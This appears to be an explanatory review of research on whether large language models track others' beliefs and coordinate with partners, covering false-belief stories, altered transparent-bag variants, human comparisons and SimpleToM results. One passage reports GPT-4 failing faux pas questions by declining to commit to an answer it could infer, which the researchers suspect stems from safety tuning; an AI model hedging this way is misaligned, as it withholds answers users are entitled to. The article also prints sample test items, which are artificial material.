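# How well large language models plan with others and predict what others will do

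## What it means to plan together and to predict another's response

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, including program code. Developers now also run them as agents, which choose an action, receive the result and choose again, often alongside people or other models. An agent working alongside others has to take account of their knowledge and plans as well as its own task. Researchers have been testing this ability since about 2022, with uneven results. A model can often state correctly what another person believes and then choose an action that doesn't take that belief into account.

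Suppose two colleagues, Maria and Tom, are editing the same report. Maria has new sales figures, and Tom has only the old ones. To work well with him, Maria has to know that he has only the old figures, predict that he will write the summary from them, and choose her own action accordingly, such as sending him the new figures or asking him to leave the summary until last. If they agree that Tom will write the summary while Maria does the tables, both also have to keep to that agreement an hour later. People do all this so habitually that the four abilities involved are hard to notice. A language model can have some of these abilities without the others, and most of the field's vocabulary exists to mark which of them a test has measured.

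### Knowing and predicting

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists usually test it with a false-belief task, in which they ask what someone who holds a mistaken belief will think or do. In the best-known version, from 1985, a child watches a short scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no grasp of other minds could pass by pointing to where it is.

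Young children fail an older version of the test, in which a boy called Maxi leaves the kitchen and his mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results: none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi had left the chocolate, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

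Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the tests, defines the order of a question as the number of mental states one must attribute to answer it. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. Some test sets go up to the fourth order. Joint work soon requires second-order reasoning. For example, if Maria thinks that Tom thinks the summary is her job, she should raise it with him.

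Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind comes from two readings of the question. Some researchers require only that a model's answers match people's, while others also require that it reach them by the same kind of computation. The paper gives the example of a lookup table, which returns the right product without multiplying. Most experiments on working with a partner test only whether a model's behaviour matches people's. That may be enough for someone who has to work with the model, provided the behaviour holds up in new situations.

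### Acting on a prediction

A person who works out that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock will start playing paper. Psychologists can assume that people will act on their predictions in this way. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper on what is wrong with existing tests, that nobody should assume the same of language models. They call the ability to predict another's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to choose actions that suit that behaviour functional theory of mind.

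Each gets its own measure. The literal one is the distance between what the partner did and what the model predicted, in the simplest case the percentage of moves it got wrong. The functional one is regret, the reward a player missed by not making the best possible response to this particular partner:

$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t^{*} - r_t \right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the player received in round $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is the reward the best response would have earned, and $T$ is the number of rounds. In 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, playing paper every time earns 100 points. A player who spreads its moves evenly over the three options earns about 0, so its regret is about 100, even if it correctly predicted "rock" every time. The even spread is the game's Nash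 equilibrium and the safest way to play against an unknown opponent, but it makes no use of what the player has learned about this one.

Riemer and colleagues accept that a player can achieve low regret without any picture of the partner's mind. The player could discover by trial and error that playing paper wins. So functional theory of mind, in their sense, is about whether behaviour fits the partner, and some psychologists would probably call it something else.

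### Agreeing on a plan and keeping to it

Joint planning means forming, agreeing on and carrying out a plan whose parts are divided among different agents. It requires more than agents doing compatible things in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle in which people scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, and only the dancers are doing something together.

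Researchers on language models borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how planning together differs from predicting another's response. For two people to share an intention to travel to Boston, Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, asks that each intend that they both go, partly because of the other's intention, and by following sub-plans that mesh and responding to each other. Each person's intention should also last only as long as the other's, and all of this should be largely out in the open between them. If you and I both intend to paint the house, but I plan to paint it all green and you plan to paint it all purple, our sub-plans don't mesh, and it seems wrong to say that we share the intention.

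Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether other psychological mechanisms could also be enough, which helps anyone who wants to apply the conditions to a machine. *When Plans Collide*, a 2026 conference paper on negotiating models, turns them into three stages at which a plan can break down. The agents have to get the information they need from each other, commit to one shared plan instead of two parallel ones, and then act on it. In the report example, Maria might never mention the new figures, the two of them might accept the first division of labour suggested, or Tom might agree to leave the summary alone and then rewrite it anyway.

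Researchers look for such breakdowns in pure coordination games, where all players receive the same payoff, so a bad result can't come from conflicting interests. The usual example is the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Hanabi also has partial observability, meaning that each player sees only part of the relevant facts. In self-play, a model plays with copies of itself, and in cross-play, it plays with a different model or an unfamiliar partner. The distinction matters because copies share habits, so they may coordinate smoothly without adapting to each other.

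Common ground is what the participants in a conversation mutually take to be understood and agreed. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

### Three formats of test

The oldest format is a story with questions. The researcher writes a scene such as Sally's and asks the model what a character believes or will do. The researcher can tightly control who saw what, each question usually has one right answer, and running thousands of items costs little. Good test sets also check for consistency. FANToM, one of the test sets in the survey by Chen and colleagues, includes several types of question about the same conversation, because a model may get one right and miss another that needs the same inference.

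But the model takes no part in the story and has no partner, so a perfect score can't show that it would adapt to one. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher also sees only which option the model chose, not how it got there. The model may also have seen the answers before. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the classic false-belief stories and their correct answers are all over the internet, so they are probably in most training data.

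In games with a score, the model takes part, its moves have consequences, and researchers can compare the outcome with the best one available. The comparison matters because a conversation between models can read well and still produce a poor result. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations between pairs of agents, and 96.2% ended in agreement, after about six turns on average. Only 0.7% of those agreements were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have made one side better off without making the other worse off. Both sides wanted the same thing on one issue, but they missed this in 76.6% of deals. These failures are hard to see in the transcripts, where the agents swap packages, make concessions and close deals.

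A low score, though, doesn't show whether the model misread the rules, made an arithmetic mistake, misjudged its partner or forgot the agreement. Researchers have two main ways of narrowing down the cause. One is to ask the model about single moments of the game as well as scoring the whole game. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) does this with 66 situations from four cooperative games. It asks three questions about each situation: one on the state of the game, one on the partner's intentions or needs, and one on the best next move, which it scores separately as joint planning.

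The other way is to give a single model all the information and let it solve the problem alone. The coordination gap is the difference between what it achieves and what several agents achieve together on the same problem. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) kept only the problems that every model in their study had solved alone, with full information, at the first attempt. If pairs of the same models then fail, the problem itself was not too hard for them. However, solving a problem from a short prompt may be easier than solving it in the middle of a long conversation, so some of the gap could still come from the length of the exchange. The single model also isn't always a reliable baseline, because it can fail even with all the information. In one case in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a fully informed model failed to divide ten tasks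 among three agents.

In the third format, agents share a task whose result the researcher can check. For example, two coding agents each add a feature to the same program, and the researcher runs the program's tests. Or two simulated robots tidy a house, and the researcher checks where things ended up. This format comes closest to what people want agents for, and agents get no credit for fluent talk unless the result works. Yao and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Khatua and colleagues, in which pairs of coding agents did 30% worse than a single agent.

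Shared work is a more realistic test than a story, but it is harder to control. A program can fail because of a bug that has nothing to do with the partner, or pass because the two halves of the job never interacted and the agents had nothing to coordinate. The researcher also can't always tell what each agent knew when something went wrong, whereas in a story that is fixed from the start.

### Three explanations of failure

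One explanation is that the model reasons through too few steps. To decide what Maria should do, it must work out what Tom has seen and what he will therefore do, and a model that answers immediately may skip some of this. If so, the same model should do better when it has more room to reason, and should improve most on problems that take the most steps, such as those involving higher-order beliefs (beliefs about what someone else believes). Making the model write down its partner's likely move before choosing its own should also help.

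Another explanation is based on the training data and has two versions. In the first, training rewards familiar patterns. Stories are full of mistaken beliefs (Little Red Riding Hood doesn't know that the wolf has eaten her grandmother), so a model can learn what usually comes next in such a story without tracking who knows what. Its errors should then favor the familiar answer. For example, if the story is changed so that Sally watches the marble being moved, the model should still tend to answer "the basket".

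In the other version, the training data lack joint work. Children learn about other minds partly through pretend play, shared attention and talk about what people want, as van Duijn and colleagues note, while language models learn almost entirely from text. On this view, extra reasoning time alone should help only a little, but practice with partners should produce gains that carry over to new partners.

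The remaining explanation is that the tests measure something else. Hu and colleagues warn that when researchers alter a story to trip up a model, they may be testing general reasoning instead of theory of mind. A game may likewise test arithmetic, or the reading of a long record of moves. If so, models should fail less once researchers remove the extra demand and leave the social part unchanged. A single agent with all the information should also fail, and people who take the same test should make mistakes in the same places. Successes can be misleading too, because companies can keep adding published test items to a model's training, which makes it look more capable while its underlying computations stay the same.

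Some of these predictions overlap. A reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in its training as well as in how long it reasons, so a better score from a reasoning model fits both the first explanation and the one about data. Varying how long a single model reasons separates the two explanations better.

Van Duijn and colleagues divide the problem differently, by where the failure occurs inside the model. The model may lack the ability. It may have the ability but not use it until a question calls for it, in which case a prompt to predict the partner's move first should help. Or it may represent the partner's belief internally without that representation affecting its choice of action. They describe an experiment that could settle the matter, in which researchers change the model's internal representation of a partner's belief in the middle of a game such as Hanabi and see whether its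 next move changes. As of October 2026, they knew of nobody who had done it.

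## False-belief stories and what happens when they are altered

The dispute over theory of mind in language models began in February 2023, with stories much like Sally's. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a paper reporting that OpenAI's newest models could pass false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Later that month, Tomer Ullman of Harvard changed a few details in two of the stories, and the best of those models failed the altered versions. Those models are now obsolete, and later ones do much better on the original stories, but researchers still disagree about what a failure on an altered story proves.

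### Forty tasks with controls

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) describes 40 false-belief tasks. Half are transfer stories like Sally's, and half are about a container with the wrong label. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. The models were trained only on text collected before September 2021, so the stories are unlikely to have been in their training data. Kosinski revised the tasks twice during 2023, partly in response to critics, and the final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

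In one of these, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before. She reads the label but doesn't open the bag or look inside. The model is then given two unfinished sentences to complete. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, which tests whether the model has kept track of the actual contents. In the second, Sam phones a friend to say what she has found a bag full of, which tests whether the model accounts for her false belief. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote "popcorn" for the first and "chocolate" for the second in all 1,000 attempts at each.

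A model could get this right by repeating whatever the label says, or by assuming that people in such stories are always mistaken. So each task includes three controls, near-copies of the story in which Sam should be right. In one she looks inside before reading the label, in another the label is correct, and in the third a cousin phones to tell her what the bag really contains. A model that always repeats the label will fail when Sam has looked inside, and one that always expects a mistake will fail all three.

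Each of the four stories also has a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. That makes eight stories with two questions each, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve one task. A model guessing between the two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

This scoring rule lowered the scores considerably. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% of the tasks in their original form, 60% after the changes to the stories, and only 20% once Kosinski added the controls. Much of its early success evidently came from a simpler method than tracking characters' beliefs. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, solving 90% of the label tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Its overall score was about the level of six-year-olds in earlier research, though the comparison is loose because psychologists rarely score children this strictly.

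Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first the model predicted that Sam would believe the bag held popcorn. Its prediction shifted towards chocolate after the sentence about the label, and became certain after the sentence saying that Sam didn't look inside. A reader keeping track of what Sam knew would respond the same way. Other researchers drew conclusions more readily from results like these. According to Hu and colleagues, Bubeck and colleagues concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind".

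### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested davinci-003, which the paper calls GPT-3.5. This model had done best in the first version of Kosinski's paper. In one alteration, the popcorn bag is made of clear plastic, and the story is explicit that you can see what is inside. The rest stays much the same. The bag is labelled "chocolate", and Sam finds it and reads the label.

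Sam has to look at the bag to read the label. Since the plastic is clear, she will see the popcorn and realise that the label is wrong. The sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" should therefore end in "popcorn", but GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

Ullman also tried an ending in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating something, which the model had to name. The model correctly preferred popcorn to chocolate, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure on this ending too, apparently because an extra space before one of the sentences tipped the model towards chocolate. If a stray space can change the answer, a single success or failure is very weak evidence for either side.

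The other alterations gave the same pattern. When the story said that Sam can't read, the model still assigned a 98% probability to her believing that the bag held chocolate, as labelled. That probability was 97% when a friend she trusts had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

In Ullman's other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The model assigned a 94% probability to John thinking the cat was in its old place even when both containers were transparent. The probability was 97% when the cat sat on top of the containers and John looked around the room, and also 97% when Mark had phoned him about the move. The model even assigned 99% to Mark believing the cat was in the basket, though Mark had moved it. This last result is less clear-cut than the others because the story includes a statement that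 neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away, which a hurried reader could take to include the move.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine that is said to have learned multiplication answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to report a 99% success rate, because the failure suggests that the machine memorised answers instead of learning a general method.

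Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail the clear-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency well, much as poor children got an intelligence-test question wrong because they had never come across the word "regatta". His first point was fair in 2023, but other researchers soon ran the larger test. The second is harder to answer. Ullman's multiplication example works because long multiplications need only the same method as short ones, and it isn't obvious that the clear-bag story needs only the same understanding as the original.

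### The larger test

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the person asking the questions. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) suspected that language models also rely on superficial cues when they seem to reason about people. They gave 15 models six sets of social-reasoning tests. One set was new and had 183 questions based on 40 stories. It included Kosinski's original stories, versions in which the character's belief is true, and up to four of Ullman's alterations for each original.

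The models did worse on the altered stories. On the transparent containers with wrong labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8% right, and Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, later found about 20% for both. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so something in these stories consistently led the models to choose the label. GPT-4 had passed 90% of Kosinski's label tasks, which included controls where the character opens the container and looks inside, so it could evidently take account of looking when the story described it. It did much worse when it had to infer that Sam would see the popcorn.

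Shapira and colleagues also asked models to reason step by step before answering. On a sample from ToMi, an older set of computer-generated stories like Sally's, this raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 70% to 73%. On a set of questions about everyday social situations, accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. So a lack of written reasoning doesn't seem to have been the main problem for the models of 2023. But prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step is a weak substitute for training it to reason, so we can't infer much about later reasoning models from these results.

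### How a model could pass without tracking beliefs

A model may pass these stories by following a familiar pattern instead of tracking who knows what. Shapira and colleagues compare two of the stories to show what that pattern might be. In one, a bottle of beer is labeled "wine". In the other, a hard drive full of audio files is labeled "video files". Both stories have a container, a label that contradicts its contents, and a newcomer who reads the label. A model trained on psychology papers containing this outline could learn to continue with the word on the label whenever the outline appears. That rule gives the right answer for the ordinary popcorn bag without any record of what Sam knows. For the clear bag, it gives the wrong answer, "chocolate", as GPT-3.5 did.

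Writing stories with new names and objects stops a model from reciting a particular text, but not from applying a rule it learned from texts with the same structure. Kosinski's controls guard against this better, because no single rule of this kind passes all eight stories. A model could still have learned several rules, such as answering with the real contents when someone looks inside and with the message when someone receives one. Ullman chose not to publish a tool for generating altered stories because developers can train models on published test items.

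Kosinski accepts that the models' training data included similar stories and treats this as part of his argument. Children also seem to learn about minds partly from stories and conversations about people who disagree or are mistaken. If models have learned to reason about beliefs, they would have done so by reading such stories. This answers the objection that exposure alone disqualifies a model, but it doesn't show whether the model is applying a large collection of rules or keeping track of what people believe.

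In July 2025 the journal that had published Kosinski's study printed a critical letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in it that scores had jumped so suddenly that developers had probably trained or engineered the newer models for such tasks. They give no direct evidence for this, and general improvement could also produce a jump. They say one sign of such training would be that a model attributes false beliefs to characters too often, in stories that merely resemble a test, such as one where the container is transparent. They also call for tests with radically different patterns from the published ones, since changing the details of a familiar story isn't enough.

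### Comparing models with people

Kosinski had compared the models with published results from children. For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested 1,907 people themselves. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's downloadable model, Llama 2, five kinds of test, each in 15 separate chats. The people and all the models were close to perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining characters' behaviour in odd short stories.

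In their review *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen many of the published tests. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for every published test, and GPT-4 did about as well on those, which weakens the criticism. But the new items followed the same logic as the old ones, so a model that had learned that logic would pass them too. Another team wrote an entire test from scratch, and Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on it.

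GPT-4 did clearly worse than people on only one of the five tests, the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is "no". GPT-3.5 got almost none of these questions right, while Llama 2, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people.

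The GPT models recognized that Jill would be hurt, but their usual wrong answer was that the story didn't specify whether Lisa knew, which is strictly true. Only two of 349 responses stated that she did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer Lisa's ignorance, considered several possibilities but been unable to rank them, or reached the right conclusion but been too cautious to state it.

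To find out, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly. So it could make the inference, and its low score came from not committing to an answer. The researchers suspect this was a side effect of measures to make its answers safer.

Llama 2's high score, by contrast, overstated its ability. The right answer in the original test is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always assumes ignorance gets full marks. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know, Llama 2's advantage disappeared. The original test had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, and in GPT-4's case rewording one question was enough to show this.

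In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote a new test of nested beliefs by hand and compared five models with adults. The best models were GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, an early Google model, both already old when the journal article came out in January 2026. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them on sixth-order questions.

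If GPT-4's main weakness had been reasoning through too few steps, these questions should have been among its worst. It usually got the clear-bag story wrong, even though that story involves only one belief. However, people probably struggle with sixth-order sentences partly because they lose track of them, while the whole text stays available to a model. GPT-4 also handled nested beliefs less reliably than this result suggests. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 study in which large models such as GPT-4 passed the standard second-order version of the Sally and Anne story but sometimes failed when the researchers reworded it.

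### Where newer models stand

The results so far are dated, since they all come from models released by 2023. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is broader and more recent. It turned 46 kinds of psychological test into 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The Llama 2 models got 45% to 55% right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got more than 80%. On the kinds of test that earlier researchers had used, average accuracy across all the models was 90% to 100% for most questions, so the classic stories no longer distinguish well between good models and better ones.

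Scores on the other tests are much less even. All the models did poorly on questions about what another person can perceive, with a median accuracy of only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy was about 15% lower on second-order false beliefs and a related task than on first-order false beliefs. It averaged around 50% on an original task, inspired by the tale of the blind men and the elephant, which tests whether a model understands that someone who relies on one sense can get the wrong idea of an object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar trouble with the clear bag, where they had to infer what a person would believe from what that person could see or touch.

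Tong and colleagues told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, which may have left them little room to work out the harder perspective questions. They also used GPT-5.1 to generate most of the items and revised or discarded any item where its answer differed from the human annotators', which probably raised GPT-5.1's own score. That advantage can't explain the general improvement, though, because Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, did about as well. The items still only require a model to choose an answer, whereas the test set SimpleToM also measures whether a model can apply what it has inferred.

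### Wording and knowledge in 41 open models

A high average also can't show how much a model relies on wording. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 41 models from five families. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them. This matters because companies usually don't disclose the size or training data of closed models, and they sometimes withdraw a model, which makes it impossible to repeat the experiment.

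The stories came from an earlier study, published in 2023. In one of them, David stores some wine in the garage, gets a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. Marta then moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back and wants to serve it. The researchers varied four things:

- whether David is away or present when Marta moves the wine
- whether the last sentence says what David "thinks" or where he "looks"
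- which of the two places the story mentions first
- which of them it mentions most recently

Each place appears exactly twice, so a model can't succeed by counting words. Twelve stories in 16 versions give 192 passages. For each one, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places as the next word:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log P(\text{start}) - \log P(\text{end})$$

The start is the garage, where David left the wine, and the end is the fridge, where Marta put it. If a model gives "garage" a probability of 60% and "fridge" 20%, the result is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive result means the model predicts that David thinks the wine is still in the garage, which is correct if he was away when Marta moved it and wrong if he saw her do it.

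In 14 of the 41 models, the log-odds shifted reliably with David's knowledge, always in the right direction. In the other 27, the researchers found no reliable shift. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 74.5%. The 613 people in the earlier study, who each completed one passage, got only about 82.7% right, even though nobody had altered the stories to trip them up.

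Size was the only property that reliably predicted accuracy; the amount of training text and extra training to follow instructions made no clear difference. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average, but the best model was less than half the size of the largest ones. Trott and colleagues separately ran seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. In this sample, larger models were more likely to be sensitive to what the character knew, but the largest ones were still less accurate than people.

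The choice of verb also mattered. Models favoured the old location more after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the", whatever David had seen. English speakers often say that someone "thinks" something when they suspect it isn't true, and a model could learn that association from text. People showed the same bias, about as strongly as the average model, but what David knew affected their answers more than it affected any model's.

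*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines* is one of several works that use a model's predictions this way, and *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the reasoning. If the predictions fully account for people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough for theory of mind. If what the character knows still helps explain people's answers after the predictions are taken into account, something else is probably involved. Trott and colleagues found that the character's knowledge still helped explain the answers for all 41 models. They conclude that patterns in language could explain the effect of "thinks" but can't yet explain how well people keep track of who knows what.

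The results show how much these models had learned from text, and a better learner might learn more. Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models, which they expect might do better, and measured only next-word predictions, with no reasoning beforehand. The study is therefore good evidence that wording influences answers in small and medium-sized models, but much weaker evidence about the best models of 2026.

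### Does failing an altered story show a lack of theory of mind?

The inference assumes that anyone with theory of mind would pass the altered story and that the story tests nothing else. Problems have emerged with both assumptions.

Strachan and colleagues tested the first by giving altered stories like Ullman's to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Nobody concludes from this that those people lack theory of mind. They may have read quickly and followed the familiar script, or not stopped to think about what transparent plastic implies. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right for either the people or the models. The result also weakens the sign that Pang and colleagues proposed. If people see false beliefs where there are none, a model that does the same hasn't necessarily been specially trained on the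 tests.

Pi and colleagues examined the other assumption. They took 14 stories with transparent containers, spelled out one missing step at a time, and ran each version 20 times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from 2023. The table shows how often each model answered correctly, as a percentage.

| What the story spells out | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
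| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| The character looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| The character looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| The character looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| The character looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

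Explaining what "transparent" means didn't help at all, so Kosinski's suggestion that the models don't understand the word probably doesn't explain their errors. Saying that the character looks at the container helped a little. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognises the contents. The checks in the last two rows show that a longer story, or any mention of a mental state, explains only part of this improvement.

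GPT-4's accuracy ranges from 20% to 90% across the rows, even though the outline of the story is the same in each. That range is hard to explain if GPT-4 was only matching the outline of a familiar story. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the failures mostly to gaps in knowledge of the physical world. A model that learned from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may not predict what a person standing in front of one would notice.

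Pi and colleagues are less forgiving, and they seem to have the better case. Working out what people know from what they can see is arguably a central part of theory of mind. The sentence that helped GPT-4 answer correctly also nearly gives away the answer, since someone who recognises the popcorn knows it is popcorn. GPT-4 could use knowledge that the story stated, but it often failed to infer that knowledge from the scene. This is a real weakness in understanding other people, though it is far from having no theory of mind at all.

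How much the weakness matters depends on whether a model only has to match people's answers or must also reach them in the same way. Hu and colleagues describe a disagreement over this question. If matching is enough, failing an item that most people also fail does not count against a model.

Ullman argued in 2023 that the process behind a model's answers matters too, so one could doubt that the model has theory of mind even if it passed every variation. We don't feel obliged to respond to a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day, because we know what produced it. Similarly, a false-belief test can be good evidence about a child but poor evidence about a model, which has read far more language than a child has heard. Kosinski replies that a machine that behaves as if it had theory of mind matters in practice, whatever happens inside it.

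Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, also doubt that stories can show whether a model simulates other minds, because it may be able to answer the questions without doing so. They had models and people play repeated games and inferred from each player's sequence of choices how deeply that player was reasoning about the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than the human players.

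## Knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge

Most false-belief tests only check whether a model can identify what a character believes or where the character will look. But beliefs also affect what else people do and whether they deserve blame. For example, a shopper who doesn't know that a product is spoiled will buy it, and shouldn't be blamed for doing so. Some researchers therefore test whether a model that can identify a character's belief can also predict and judge the character's behaviour. Others have models play repeated games, and test whether a model that can predict its partner's next move uses that prediction to choose its own. Models from 2023 to 2025 often failed to use the beliefs and moves they had correctly identified, though some of the most striking failures were partly due to how the researchers asked the question.

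### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test set of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (She will pay.)
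- She pays for the chips. Is that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story doesn't mention that Mary can't see into the can, so the model has to infer this from background information: the can is opaque, and shoppers don't usually open one before paying. The researchers kept words like "sees" and "notices" out of the stories because in older test sets a model could rely on those words instead of reasoning about the scene. The stories cover ten kinds of everyday situation, including restaurant kitchens, second-hand sales and locked phones. Four language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators approved.

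Gu and colleagues have kept adding models since 2024, up to GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for nine of the 21 models. The last four in the table are reasoning models. Guessing would give 50% on every question.

| Model and version | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
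| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Every model in the table except GPT-3.5 nearly always recognised that people like Mary don't know about the problem. The models did much worse at predicting what such a person would do as a result. The difference between GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4 from 19 months earlier was within the margin of error on these predictions.

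On the judgment question, most of the models scored far below 50%, which means they were consistently wrong, not just unsure. Llama 3.1 405B called ordinary behaviour unreasonable nine times out of ten. The most likely explanation is that these models based their answers on what the reader knows (the chips are mouldy, so Mary shouldn't buy them) instead of what Mary knows.

This error is the reverse of the one on the transparent popcorn bag, where models attributed to Sam a false belief that she couldn't have had. A tendency to continue with whatever usually comes next could explain both errors, whereas a general tendency to assume that people are ignorant, or that they are well informed, could not. In stories about mislabelled containers the newcomer is usually fooled, and in texts that mention mouldy food people usually avoid it. Consistent with this explanation, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude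 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged behaviour best, though still badly, in stories about containers with unexpected contents, which are the ones most like the classic tests.

People had much less trouble, and their accuracy stayed fairly steady across all three questions when Gu and colleagues tested them on 50 of the stories.

### Reminders, hints and longer reasoning

A model that can identify that Mary is unaware of the mould may only need a reminder of this when it predicts or judges her behaviour. Gu and colleagues tested this on three models by adding different kinds of help to the prompt. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy in predicting what the person will do, and the second is the accuracy in judging whether that behaviour was reasonable.

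| Help in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| An instruction to think step by step | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| The model's own answer about awareness | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| Step by step, with a hint to consider what each person is aware of | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
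| The hint and the model's own answer | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

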